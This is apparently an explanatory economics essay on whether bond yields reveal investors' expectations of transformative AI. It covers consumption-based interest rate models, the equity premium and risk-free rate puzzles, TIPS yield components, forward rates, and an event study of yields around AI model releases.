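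The table shows interest rates in the first year after households learn that TAI is possible. Without that prospect, the rate would be 2.8%. Maresca uses two sets of arrival dates, one based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and one on Metaculus forecasts, which put more probability on the next few years.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra dates | 30-year rate, Cotra dates | One-year rate, Metaculus dates | 30-year rate, Metaculus dates |
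|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Households initially save about 80% of output when λ is 1, but run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years when λ is 0. Maresca compares the competition to a prisoner's dilemma. Each household saves to get ahead of the others, but because they all do this, their shares stay the same and they all consume less than they would like.

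High saving usually goes with low interest rates, because savers compete to lend. Here they compete to own capital. All the extra capital lowers the return on each machine, as usual, but a machine also brings its owner a claim on AI labour, while a bond does not. If the bond rate were as low as the return on capital, every household would try to borrow in order to buy more capital. The bond rate has to rise until they stop. Writing r_b for the bond rate and r_k for the return on capital, the gap is roughly

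(r_b − r_k) × E[u′(C₁)] = h × λ × V/k

where V is the value, in utility, of all the AI wages the household will receive if TAI arrives next year. The gap grows with the arrival probability h and with λ, and disappears once TAI has arrived and the shares are settled.

The Euler equation for bonds still holds. Households have cut their consumption so sharply that they expect it to grow quickly as their capital builds up, even if TAI does not arrive next year. With η at 1 and ρ at about 1%, a one-year rate of 9.9% corresponds to consumption growth of about 9%.

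This result depends on the allocation rule counting only capital towards a household's share of AI labour, which lets a household improve its position by borrowing to buy capital. If net wealth counted instead, a loan would bring no advantage, and government bonds would be as useful as machines. The gap would then disappear, and the extra saving would push down the bond rate along with the return on capital. Which version is more realistic depends on how people will gain control of AI. Control may come from owning chips or shares in AI companies, as in Maresca's rule. But if the rich can buy a share of AI labour when TAI arrives, or secure one through politics, bonds might serve just as well.

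Maresca calls the 80% saving rate extreme and expects borrowing limits, differing beliefs and gradual automation to moderate it. His households are identical, so they never lend to one another, and the interest rate in the table is the rate at which none of them wants to borrow or lend. He also leaves out investment that produces more AI labour, which would make the competition less zero-sum. In a more varied population, many savers would not expect to win any AI labour however much capital they bought, and they would be content to hold short-term bonds at about the 3.1% in the first row of the table. If those competing for AI labour could borrow only limited amounts from these savers, short-term rates could stay close to that level.

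## Why consumption models misjudge the level of interest rates

With no chance of TAI, the 2023 calibration predicts a 30-year real rate of 2.8%, but the actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues therefore rely only on the model's estimate of how much TAI would change the rate. Whether this is justified depends on why the model's rate is too high, which economists have debated since the 1980s.

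### The equity premium puzzle

Mehra and Prescott (1985) asked in *The Equity Premium* whether a model with a single household could explain the returns on both shares and safe short-term debt. Between 1889 and 1978, US shares earned an average real return of 6.98% a year, while Treasury bills and similar debt earned 0.80%. The difference, 6.18 percentage points, is called the equity premium.

Investors want a higher return on shares than on safe assets because shares tend to do badly when people are poor and an extra dollar matters most. In the model, a share is a claim on the economy's output, all of which households consume. The premium on a share is then roughly γVar, where γ is risk aversion and Var is the variance of consumption growth. Consumption per person grew by an average of 1.8% a year, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so Var is 0.0013. Each unit of risk aversion therefore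 adds only 0.13 percentage points to the premium.

In this model γ equals η, so high risk aversion also affects the safe rate. Mehra and Prescott tried values of up to 10 and kept those that gave a safe rate between 0 and 4%. Even with no time preference, η has to stay below about 2.6 to meet that condition, and at 2.6 the premium is about 0.3 points. The largest premium they found was 0.35 points, about one-eighteenth of the actual figure. They also tried more extreme growth rates, and shares that receive only the tenth of output left over after fixed payments such as wages. Neither change raised the premium by as much as 0.1 points.

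### The risk-free rate puzzle

Much higher risk aversion can produce the right premium. Weil (1989), in *The Equity Premium Puzzle and the Risk-Free Rate Puzzle*, gets 6.25% when γ and η are both 20. Good and bad years tend to alternate in his version, which makes share prices swing more and raises the premium well above γVar. But with his time preference of about 5%, the formula for uncertain growth gives a safe rate of

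r = ρ + ηg − ½η²Var = 5.1% + 20 × 1.72% − ½ × 20² × 0.0013 = 13.5%

The formula is only approximate for such a high η, and Weil's exact result is 18.65%. Because γ and η are the same number here, people cautious enough to demand a 6% premium are also so eager to spend their future income now that only a very high interest rate stops them from borrowing.

Weil showed that Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate γ from η, don't solve this. If growth in one year is independent of growth in the year before, the equity premium depends only on γ, so changing η cannot raise it. His results are similar when growth follows its historical pattern.

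| Risk aversion (γ) | η | Equity premium (%) | Safe real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.45 | 25.0% |
| 20 | 20 | 6.25 | 18.7% |
| 45 | 10 | 5.72 | 0.9% |
| US average, 1889–1978 | | 6.20 | 0.75% |

A γ of 45 fits both returns, but someone that cautious would give up 8.6% of her consumption to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10%. Weil thought a γ near 1 more realistic, and he took an η of 10 from Hall's estimate of the EIS. With those values, the model's equity premium is far too small and its safe rate, about 25%, is far too high. Weil named the second problem the risk-free rate puzzle, the question of why safe interest rates are so low if people are so reluctant to shift consumption over time.

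Mehra and Prescott had already suggested that the low safe rate might be the real puzzle. They wrote that with a risk aversion of 2, the safe rate would be at least 3.7%. That figure is twice the growth rate. Precautionary saving lowers it to about 3.2%, still far above the observed 0.80%.

Chow and colleagues' error of 1.2 points is fairly small because they set η to 1. If η were 3, which is closer to the estimates from individual households, and ρ and growth stayed the same, the Ramsey rule would predict a rate of 6.4%, almost five points above the market rate.

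### Rates that move in the wrong direction

If the model's rate were always too high by the same amount, we could subtract the error. *Euler Equations and Money Market Interest Rates* (Canzoneri, Cumby and Diba, 2002) compares the model's rate with actual rates over time. It uses US data from the mid-1960s to 1999 to forecast consumption growth for the next quarter, then puts the forecasts into the Euler equation with an η of 2.

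The resulting real rate averaged 7.20%, compared with 2.73% in the money market, where banks make very short-term loans to each other. The two rates tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.38. When the Federal Reserve raised rates sharply between 1979 and 1982 to bring down inflation, the market rate rose while the model's rate fell. The standard deviations and correlation of the two rates imply that the gap between them had a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points, which is more than the three points that TAI adds in the 2023 calibration.

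In the earlier example, consumption fell as soon as the central bank raised rates and then recovered. In the data, it keeps falling for several quarters after the rate increase, so expected consumption growth is low while the market rate is high.

Canzoneri and colleagues allowed for people who can't borrow by assuming that about half of all income goes to households that spend everything they earn. This only changed the correlation to −0.23. They also tried three models in which people get used to a certain standard of living. In one, the real rate ranged from −62% to 94%. Another, by John Campbell and John Cochrane, produced an average rate of 2.31%, close to the actual one, but the correlation between the model's rate and the market rate was again −0.38. A model can therefore get the level right and still get changes wrong. In the published version, Canzoneri, Cumby and Diba (2007) report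 that the correlations between the models' rates and the Federal Funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main target, are "generally negative".

This is weaker evidence about 30-year yields, because a long yield depends on growth over decades and errors that last a few quarters mostly average out. But the cause of the errors still matters. Gareis and Mayer (2013), in *Euler equations and money market interest rates*, show in simulations that changes in risk premiums can produce the negative correlation even if monetary policy plays no part. If they are right, the gap between model and market depends on how worried investors are, which news about AI could change.

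### Caution about growth that may not come

Economists have proposed many repairs to the model but haven't agreed on one. Nearly two decades after their original article, Mehra and Prescott (2003), in *The Equity Premium in Retrospect*, were still reviewing attempts to explain the premium. Most repairs lower the predicted safe rate, but their consequences for the TAI effect differ greatly.

Bansal and Yaron's model of long-run risk nearly matches both returns, because slow changes in expected growth make shares risky and a high EIS keeps the safe rate low. But its risk aversion of 10 also removes most of the effect of aligned TAI. In the earlier example with an η of 1, the effect on the 30-year yield fell to about half a percentage point.

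We can't correct for a model's error in the level of interest rates by subtracting its predicted rate without TAI from its predicted rate with TAI. The preferences assumed in the model determine both the level of the rate and how it responds to uncertain growth, so replacing them to correct the level also changes the response.

### Rare disasters

In 1988, Thomas Rietz proposed that investors demand a high return on shares because they fear a collapse that doesn't appear in the US data. Weil called the most extreme scenarios "somewhat absurd" and found that milder ones left both puzzles in place. Robert Barro revived the idea in 2006 using twentieth-century wars and depressions. He put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1.5% to 2%, with falls in output per person of 15% to 64%.

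To see how this works, suppose consumption normally grows by 1.8% a year, but each year there is a 1.5% chance that it also falls permanently by 40%. Let η and γ both be 4 and ρ be 3%. After such a fall, an extra unit of consumption is worth almost eight times as much as otherwise, so people will pay a lot for a bond that still pays out. The one-year bond price is

P = (1/1.03) × 1.018⁻⁴ × (0.985 + 0.015 × 0.6⁻⁴) = 0.995

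With a small chance of disaster, the model gives a real rate of 0.5%, compared with 10.6% if disasters were impossible. Shares lose value when consumption falls in a disaster, so investors require a premium of 3.8 percentage points to hold them. The risk of disaster therefore explains a large part of both the low real rate and the high premium on shares.

If TAI doesn't affect the chance or size of these disasters, including them in the model doesn't change how much TAI raises yields. The term in brackets appears once for every year of a bond's life, whether or not TAI arrives, so it cancels when we compare the bond's price with its price without TAI. The 2023 probabilities still add a little over three percentage points to the 30-year yield.

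But suppose investors also conclude that AI raises the yearly chance of such a disaster from 1.5% to 2%, perhaps because it makes wars more likely. The safe rate then falls from 0.5% to −2.5%, which cancels nearly all of the TAI effect. A half-point increase in the yearly risk of extinction would raise the rate by only about half a point. AI that made ordinary disasters less likely could raise real rates by several points even without explosive growth.

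With η and γ at 1, the half-point increase in disaster risk would lower the rate by only 0.3 points. But the equity premium would then be 0.4 points, too small to match the observed premium, which is the problem Mehra and Prescott identified. Disasters can explain the premium only if people care about them a great deal, and then small changes in their probability change bond yields a lot.

AI could be the disaster for most investors if it reduces their wages and consumption. Chen adds that extinction is most likely in the same futures where AI is powerful enough to produce enormous growth. If so, investors have to consider growth, lost wages and extinction together, whereas the calibration largely treats them as separate risks.

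### Income risk and the value of safe bonds

Mehra and Prescott suspected that the solution involved trades that people can't make, such as insurance contracts that nobody could enforce, and Weil agreed. One person's consumption is much riskier than the national average, because a job loss that cuts her consumption hardly changes the average. People who can't insure against such losses save more, and they demand a higher return on shares if bad times for the economy make these losses more likely.

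In the formula r = ρ + ηg − κ, where κ is the effect of personal income risk, a κ of 1.2 points would close the gap between 2.8% and 1.6%. If η is 1, a yearly chance of about 5% that the marginal saver falls a fifth behind the rest of the economy would produce a κ of that size. As long as κ stays at 1.2 points, it doesn't change the estimated effect of TAI on interest rates. But if the prospect of TAI raised that chance to about 17% in every year of the bond's life, the increase in κ would offset the three points that TAI adds.

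Maresca's two models show how much this matters. His 2025 model, with identical households, predicts higher interest rates before TAI, while his 2026 model, with households that differ, predicts slightly lower yields. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the 2026 model starts with an equity premium of 6%, close to the historical average, so it avoids the simple model's most obvious failure. Its opposite prediction is therefore hard to dismiss as the result of a less realistic starting point.

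Investors may also accept a low yield on government bonds because the bonds are safe and easy to sell. Canzoneri and colleagues mention models in which bonds help people make transactions, much as money does. If these advantages are worth s percentage points a year, the market rate is the Euler equation's rate minus s. A constant s lowers the rate but doesn't change how much expecting TAI raises it. If AI made investors nervous and s rose by one point, the 30-year yield would fall by about 0.1 points if they expected the rise to last three years, and by a full point if they expected it to be permanent.

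There is little direct evidence on how AI news changes these risks. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that changes in uncertainty about growth don't seem to explain how yields moved when labs released new AI models. However, they assume that people can insure against every event, so their model leaves out changes in personal income risk. It also has no separate term for the demand for safe bonds.

### When the level error cancels

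Chow and colleagues defend their calibration by arguing that "changing the level does not change its directional predictions". This is exactly right for some corrections to the model. Suppose the correct bond price is the model's price multiplied by a factor F that represents everything the model omits. If F is the same whether or not investors expect TAI, it cancels out of the ratio between the price when they expect TAI and the price when they don't, so the model's TAI effect is correct however wrong its price level is. Disaster risk, income risk and the demand for safe bonds all meet this condition if AI doesn't affect them.

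Even then, the market shows us only one interest rate, the one that reflects whatever investors currently believe. Write e for the model's error in percentage points. At the end of 2022,

1.6 = 2.8 + TAI effect − e

We get an error e of 1.2 points only by assuming that the TAI effect is zero, so we can't use it as evidence that investors saw no chance of TAI. If we estimate e from Mehra and Prescott's long-run averages, with the same η and ρ, the model predicts 2.8% and safe short-term debt earned 0.8%, so e is 2.0. The TAI effect is then 0.8 points, a little less than a 20% chance of TAI by 2043 would produce. This e is probably too large for 30-year bonds, which usually pay more than short-term debt, but the example shows how much the estimated TAI effect depends on e.

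Studying changes in the rate avoids this problem only if e stays constant, and over long periods it hasn't. In Mehra and Prescott's data, consumption per person grew by 2.3% a year between 1889 and 1898 and by 2.2% between 1939 and 1948. Safe debt earned a real return of 5.8% a year in the first decade and −5.8% in the second. War, price controls and unexpected inflation explain much of the second figure, so the returns investors expected probably differed less than the actual returns. But across all nine decades, the correlation between growth and the safe return is only about 0.2.

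The defence is most convincing for very short timelines. In the simple model, a 50% chance of TAI within five years, with the same yearly probability afterwards, adds 13 percentage points to the 30-year yield. A change in income risk or in the demand for safe bonds would have to be enormous to hide that. But the 13 points are in doubt if people are as risk-averse as Bansal and Yaron assume. With an η of 1 and a γ of 10, the 1 in 64 chance that TAI hasn't arrived after 30 years keeps the prospect of aligned TAI from lowering the bond's price.

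## Measuring expected real rates from bonds

The model's error also depends on how well a bond yield measures the real interest rate in the Euler equation. Chow and colleagues use raw yields on inflation-linked bonds, though they acknowledge that risk premiums, thin trading and quirks in the bonds' design affect these yields. Raw yields are good enough for their regressions, which test whether yields and growth move together. But to compare a yield with the calibrated model's prediction, we need to know how much of the yield is a safe real return.

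### How an inflation-linked bond pays

In July 2026, the US Treasury first sold a ten-year TIPS with a coupon, or yearly interest rate, of 2.375%. The Treasury adjusts the bond's principal, the amount it will repay, for changes in consumer prices and pays interest on the adjusted amount. With no inflation, an investor who owns $1,000 of the bond receives $23.75 a year. If prices rise by 2.15% a year, the principal reaches $1,237 after ten years, and the yearly interest grows to about $29.

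When the Treasury sold more of this bond on 19 November, investors got a real yield of 2.903%, according to the German news report *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). An ordinary ten-year Treasury bond yielded 5.05%. The gap of 2.15 percentage points is the break-even rate, the inflation rate at which both bonds earn the same. It roughly measures the inflation investors expect.

Two features of TIPS keep the yield from being an exact real return. The Treasury adjusts payments using price data about three months old, so a payment doesn't reflect the most recent inflation. It also repays at least the original principal at maturity, even if prices have fallen. This deflation floor makes the bond more valuable and so lowers its yield, but mainly while the bond is new. Prices would have to fall by only 0.9% in total to trigger the floor on the bond sold in November, compared with 23% for a bond whose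 principal has already grown by 30%. Index-linked gilts, the British equivalent of TIPS, have no such floor.

### From bond prices to a yield curve

TIPS pay interest every six months, so the price of a single bond combines the values of payments on many dates. To separate them, economists fit a curve to the prices of many bonds at once. Refet Gürkaynak, Brian Sack and Jonathan Wright, who built a widely used curve for the US, write the forward rate n years from now as

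f(n) = a₀ + a₁e^(−n/b₁) + a₂(n/b₁)e^(−n/b₁) + a₃(n/b₂)e^(−n/b₂)

They choose the six constants so that the bond prices implied by the formula are as close as possible to actual prices. The curve approaches a₀ at very long maturities, and the other terms let it slope and bend at shorter ones. The Bank of England uses a more flexible method that joins many short curves smoothly and penalises sharp bends, most heavily at long maturities.

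Both methods produce smooth curves, which makes expectations of TAI harder to detect. A fitted curve would spread the one-year jump in forward rates from the earlier extinction example over several years. Comparing two bonds that mature just before and just after the jump would show it more clearly. This doesn't work for the late 2030s, because no TIPS matures between July 2036 and February 2040. The bonds on either side of the gap give only the average forward rate across it.

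The U.S. Treasury publishes yields from its own curve, which it fits to bid prices for recently auctioned TIPS, according to its *Interest Rate Statistics*. These are par yields, meaning the coupon rates at which bonds would sell for exactly their principal. The 30-year par yield partly reflects interest paid in earlier years, so when yields rise with maturity, it is slightly lower than the yield on a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years. The calibration uses single-payment bonds.

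### Working out a forward rate

Suppose single-payment bonds have real yields of 2.0% over ten years and 2.5% over 30. An investor can lend for 30 years at once, or lend for ten years and then lend the proceeds for another 20 at a rate f agreed today. Both must earn the same:

(1 + f)²⁰ = 1.025³⁰ / 1.02¹⁰

This gives f of about 2.75%. The 30-year yield is only 2.5% because it averages f with the lower rate for the first ten years.

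The table compares two beliefs about when TAI will arrive. It assumes that the real rate would be 2.8% without TAI and that TAI makes bonds worthless as soon as it arrives.

| Yearly arrival probability | 10-year yield | 30-year yield | Forward rate for years 11 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% for 30 years | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 8.7% for ten years, then zero | 12.6% | 6.0% | 2.8% |

Someone who looked only at the 30-year yield couldn't tell these beliefs apart. Distant forward rates also exclude most of the effect of monetary policy, since a central bank that raises rates now to fight inflation will have finished long before year 11.

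However, forward rates magnify errors in the yields used to calculate them. The forward rate in the example is roughly 1.5 times the 30-year yield minus half the ten-year yield, so an error of 0.2 percentage points in the 30-year yield causes an error of 0.3 points in the forward rate. If the forward rate covered a shorter period at the end, such as years 26 to 30, the same yield error would cause a forward-rate error several times larger.

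### What a yield contains

Economists usually split the yield on a TIPS into four parts:

yield = average expected short-term real rate + term premium + liquidity premium − value of the deflation floor

The liquidity premium is the extra return investors want because TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds. An ordinary bond's yield contains the first two parts, plus expected inflation and an inflation risk premium, which compensates investors for the risk that inflation turns out differently than expected. Economists can estimate all of these parts by modelling both kinds of bond together, usually using inflation forecasts from surveys as well.

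The liquidity premium has sometimes been large. D'Amico, Kim and Wei (2014) estimated it at up to one percentage point when TIPS were new and up to 3.5 points during the financial crisis. For British gilts, it reached almost 2.5 points. The published version, *Tips from TIPS* (2018), put the US peak at three points and found that the delay in inflation adjustment and the deflation floor mattered much less. An update, the Federal Reserve's *Tips from TIPS* (2019), shows that the premium fell from about one point in 2003 to around zero by 2005 and returned to that level after the crisis.

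At its crisis peak, the premium was therefore about as large as the effect of the 2023 arrival probabilities on the 30-year yield. Anyone who treated TIPS yields in late 2008 as safe real rates might have concluded that investors suddenly expected explosive growth. The premium rose somewhat less in the forward rate for years six to ten, so using forward rates partly avoids this problem.

A liquidity premium would have strengthened Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument when they wrote their post. If 0.3 percentage points of the 1.6% yield at the end of 2022 had been compensation for thin trading, the safe real rate would have been 1.3%, even further below the rate the model predicts if investors expect TAI.

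Other models give different results because they decompose yields differently. In *Inflation Expectations and Risk Premiums in an Arbitrage-Free Model* (2010), Jens Christensen, Jose Lopez and Glenn Rudebusch leave out a separate liquidity premium and find an inflation risk premium close to zero on average. In a later paper, they estimate that the value of the deflation floor was near zero before the crisis but averaged about 0.4 percentage points on five-year bonds in 2009. *The TIPS Liquidity Premium* estimates the cost of thin trading from the prices of individual bonds, which become harder to buy as long-term investors buy and hold them. It finds a "sizable" premium that rises in bad times, and accounting for this premium improves its inflation forecasts.

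Bond prices alone don't determine the safe real rate. Suppose a ten-year TIPS yields 2.4% and an ordinary ten-year bond yields 4.6%. Under one model, the gap of 2.2 points might be entirely expected inflation, which makes the safe real rate 2.4%. Under another, the same gap might reflect expected inflation of 2.4% plus an inflation risk premium of 0.1 points, minus a liquidity premium of 0.3 points in the TIPS yield, which makes the safe real rate 2.1%. In the calibration, a 10% chance of TAI by 2043 adds 0.5 points to the 30-year yield, so a disagreement of 0.3 points between models is enough to obscure much of the effect.

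Ordinary Treasury bonds also have a liquidity premium, because some are easier to sell than others. *Nominal US Treasuries Embed Liquidity Premiums Too* criticises standard models, including the one by D'Amico and colleagues, for ignoring this. The D'Amico estimate therefore measures how much harder TIPS are to sell than ordinary bonds, and it might not change if investors became keener to hold both.

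### Why the term premium is part of the signal

Expecting TAI changes the term premium, so it would be a mistake to remove the premium and use only expected short-term rates.

In the earlier example, growth has a 10% chance of jumping to 30% for a decade. The one-year rate is 5.3% today. From next year on, it will be 31.3% if the boom has come and 3.0% if it hasn't, or about 5.9% on average. Expected one-year rates average 5.8% over the whole decade, but the ten-year bond yields only 4.0%, so the term premium is −1.8 percentage points.

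Investors accept the lower yield on a ten-year bond because rolling over one-year loans earns the most in a boom, when they are already rich and need the money least. If the boom doesn't come, the bond earns more than the short loans. The Euler equation for a long bond already accounts for this, so the calibration predicts the whole yield on a safe bond, including its term premium. The observed yield needs adjusting only for the liquidity premium and the deflation floor.

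Estimates of the term premium also become unreliable at long horizons. Suppose the short-term real rate is 2.0% today, its long-run average is 0.5%, and the forward rate 20 years from now is 3.0%. If the short rate usually moves halfway back to its average in three years, investors should expect it to be about 0.5% in 20 years, leaving a term premium of 2.5 percentage points. If it takes 20 years to move halfway back, they should expect 1.25%, and the premium is 1.75 points. A few decades of data contain too few long swings in real rates to determine which speed is right.

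The models from the two leading groups use TIPS with maturities of up to ten years, so neither separates a 30-year yield into expected rates and premiums. Such models are also estimated from past data, which contain nothing like TAI. If investors began to expect very high real rates after 2040, a model that assumes rates return to their historical average would probably attribute most of the rise in distant forward rates to the term premium.

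### Real yields in 2022 and 2026

On 4 August 2026, the five-year real yield in the US was 2.14%, according to the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The table compares longer-term rates on that day with those at the end of 2022.

| US real rate | End of 2022 | 4 August 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year yield | 1.6% | 2.40% | 0.8 |
| 30-year yield | 1.6% | 2.96% | 1.4 |
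| Forward rate for years 11 to 30 | 1.6% | 3.5% | 1.9 |

The forward rate for 2026 uses single-payment yields of about 2.4% and 3.1%. These follow from the par yields in the table if yields change steadily between the published maturities. Treating the par yields as single-payment yields would give a forward rate of only 3.2%. With either method, the rate for the distant years has about doubled and has risen more than the 30-year yield.

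Yields have continued to rise. The ten-year real yield averaged 2.78% in October, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The November auction of ten-year TIPS had a yield of 2.903%, the highest since the July 2002 auction.

Yields were also low before the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues note that the ten-year real yield had been below −1% as recently as March of that year. FRED's *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed* (2026), which covers TIPS with more than ten years to maturity, shows average yields of −0.31% in 2021, 0.85% in 2022 and 2.45% in 2025. The argument was therefore first made near the low point of a large swing in real yields.

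The change in Britain is larger. The 30-year real yield of 2.2% that Freeman and Groom report for June 2026 is more than four points higher than the −2.4% at which the government sold its 50-year bond in autumn 2021, though the two maturities are not directly comparable. Both yields are relative to the retail price index, which has usually risen almost a percentage point a year faster than the consumer price index. The government plans to bring the two indices into line in 2030, so the 50-year yield in 2021 was about −2.2% relative to consumer prices.

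Yields on ordinary gilts are a poor substitute for more recent data on real yields, because converting them to real yields requires an assumption about expected inflation. The 30-year ordinary gilt yielded 5.82% on 17 November 2026, according to the German news report *UK-Gilts*. That is a real yield of 2.7% if investors expect inflation of 3% a year, but 2.2% if they expect 3.5%.

### Pension funds and very long leases

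With η at 1 and ρ at 1%, the Ramsey rule gives a 50-year real rate of −2.4% only if people expect consumption to shrink by about 3.4% a year, to less than a fifth of its starting level after 50 years. Hardly anyone expected that in 2021. Fear of disasters may have lowered the yield, but demand from British pension funds was probably also an important reason it was so low.

Many of these funds have promised pensions that rise with inflation, so they buy long index-linked gilts, whose payments also rise with inflation. They buy them even at very low yields because they need to be able to pay the pensions. A fund also uses bond yields to calculate how much money it needs today to pay future pensions. When yields fall, that amount rises, so the fund may want even more bonds to cover it.

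The effect can also reverse. In September 2022, long gilt yields jumped by more than a percentage point within days. A government announcement of tax cuts caused an initial rise, and many pension funds that had borrowed to increase their exposure to gilts then had to sell bonds to meet demands for cash. The jump was unrelated to news about growth in the 2050s. Long British yields are therefore weaker evidence about growth or extinction than their maturities suggest.

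British home prices provide evidence about real rates over much longer periods than any bond does. Many flats come with a lease of 99 to 999 years, after which the property returns to the owner of the land, whereas the buyer of a freehold owns the property for ever. The difference in price between a freehold and an otherwise identical home with a 100-year lease is therefore today's value of living there, or collecting rent, from year 100 onwards.

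If rents grow at a constant rate g and buyers discount them at r, the share of a freehold's value that comes after year T is

e^(−(r − g)T)

If a home with a 100-year lease sells for 10% less than a freehold, the discount rate r is 2.3 percentage points higher than rent growth. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015), Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel studied home sales in Britain and Singapore up to 2013. They found that homes with 100-year leases sold for over 10% less than freeholds, and concluded that buyers discounted rents more than 100 years away at less than 2.6% a year. Homes with leases of 700 years or more sold for about the same price as freeholds, which suggests that buyers did not dislike leases as such.

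Rents are risky, so this is not directly comparable with the yield on a safe bond, but it does suggest that home buyers did not expect a high and lasting risk of extinction. The 2023 arrival probabilities, with 4% a year continuing indefinitely, leave only a 2% chance that TAI has not arrived after 100 years. If TAI were certain to cause extinction, rents due after those 100 years would lose 98% of their value today, and buyers would have little reason to pay extra for a freehold. Aligned TAI could instead make distant rents more valuable, because land might stay scarce while most other goods became abundant, and rents could then rise as fast as incomes.

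## How bond yields have moved when AI models were released

The level of a bond yield depends on many things besides AI, such as pension rules and monetary policy. Changes in yields around the release of a new AI model are easier to interpret, because most other influences would change on the same dates only by coincidence. If the consumption-smoothing argument is right and strong new models lead investors to expect TAI sooner, long-term real yields should rise around these releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found that they fell.

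### Thirty releases by four laboratories

In the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi use major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Models from these four companies most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The 30 release dates run from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to December 2025, and 16 are in 2025.

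The main window covers 30 trading days, or about six weeks, on either side of each release. A shorter one covers 15 days on either side. Around the average release, yields on ordinary Treasury bonds fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later.

Laboratories often release models within days of each other, so many trading days belong to several windows. To deal with this, Andrews and Farboodi estimate

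Δyₜ = Σⱼ αⱼNⱼₜ + error

Here Δyₜ is the change in a yield on day t, Nⱼₜ is the number of models released j trading days earlier (or later, if j is negative), and αⱼ is the typical change j days after a release. On 7 August 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5, two trading days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and 21 after xAI released Grok 4. The equation models that day's change in yields as α₀ + α₂ + α₂₁. Adding up the αs from day −30 to day 30 gives the total change around a release. The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up.

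Yields often move by ten basis points within a few weeks for reasons unrelated to AI. Andrews and Farboodi therefore run a permutation test. They replace the release dates with random trading days from the same year 5,000 times and count how often the random dates produce an equally large change. The test assumes that laboratories don't time their releases in response to one another. A time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the real dates and shifting the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs many months of data after each release, so it leaves out the eight releases after 7 July 2025.

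### Yields fell most when the news about AI was good

Andrews and Farboodi separate impressive releases from disappointing ones using the Metaculus forecast of when the first general AI system will arrive. In the weeks around 17 of the releases, the median forecast moved to an earlier date, which they count as good news about the speed of AI progress. Around the other 13, it moved to a later date.

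The table shows p-values for the change in yields, corrected for testing many maturities at once. A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect.

| Releases | Permutation test, 15 days | Permutation test, 30 days | Time-shift test, 15 days | Time-shift test, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 17 with an earlier forecast | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
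| 13 with a later forecast | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Yields fell mainly around the good-news releases. In the shorter window, ten-year TIPS yields also tended to fall most where the forecast date moved earlier by the most (rank correlation 0.61). In the longer window, the correlation is only 0.22 and no longer significant.

Around model releases that were good news, ordinary Treasury yields fell by similar amounts at all maturities, but TIPS yields fell most at short maturities. New beliefs about growth in the late 2030s should mainly affect long bonds, so part of the fall may come from expectations about the next few years, including central bank policy.

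Yields did not rise around the other 13 releases, perhaps because they were not really bad news. The Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the good-news releases.

This is worse for the consumption-smoothing argument than no reaction. If investors ignored AI, we could learn nothing about it from yields. But if good news about AI lowers yields, yields could stay low even while investors expect rapid progress.

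### From pessimism to several possible explanations

The first version of the study, from July 2025, covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024 from five laboratories, including DeepSeek in China. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it. In their model, this meant that the average release lowered the yearly chance of "doom" or "bliss" by 0.132 percentage points, or expected yearly growth by 0.132/η points, or some of each. They suggested that the new models had made investors more pessimistic about AI's effects. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* gave a wider audience the same interpretation, that investors may doubt AI will do much for living standards.

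In that version, yields moved by about the usual amount around model releases, but more often down. The size of the moves surprised Andrews and Farboodi, because yields should move more than usual, up or down, if investors learn more about AI from releases than on ordinary days. The p-values for TIPS and corporate bonds in that version are also identical to the last digit, almost certainly because of a copying error.

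In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi still conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. But they now treat pessimism as one of several explanations for the falls in yields, and say their data can't settle which is right. The new Metaculus results make disappointment with the releases a less plausible explanation, because yields fell most when forecasters were positively surprised.

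### Lower growth or less chance of doom

To put a size on the change in beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi look at forward rates for the years after year ten. Writing h for the yearly chance of doom or bliss and m for the number of years the forward rate covers, their formula says

change in forward rate = ηΔg + Δh − ½η² × m × ΔVar

The estimated change in bond yields is −0.098 + 0.0003m percentage points per release. If η is 2 and only growth expectations changed, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year. If only h changed, the average release lowered h by 0.098 points.

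Over 30 releases, those numbers add up to totals that are hard to believe. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, enough to take someone who expected 1.8% down to about 0.3%. Alternatively, h would have fallen by 2.93 points. But the 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so if it had included 2.9 points for doom or bliss, it would have been about −1.3% without them. The totals are easier to believe if news between releases had the opposite effect, since the estimates compare release dates with other dates.

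Ordinary Treasury bonds with maturities of nine years or more rose in price relative to TIPS, which suggests that investors expected less inflation in the long run. A lower chance of doom or bliss cannot fully explain the price changes, because it would raise the prices of ordinary bonds and TIPS by the same percentage.

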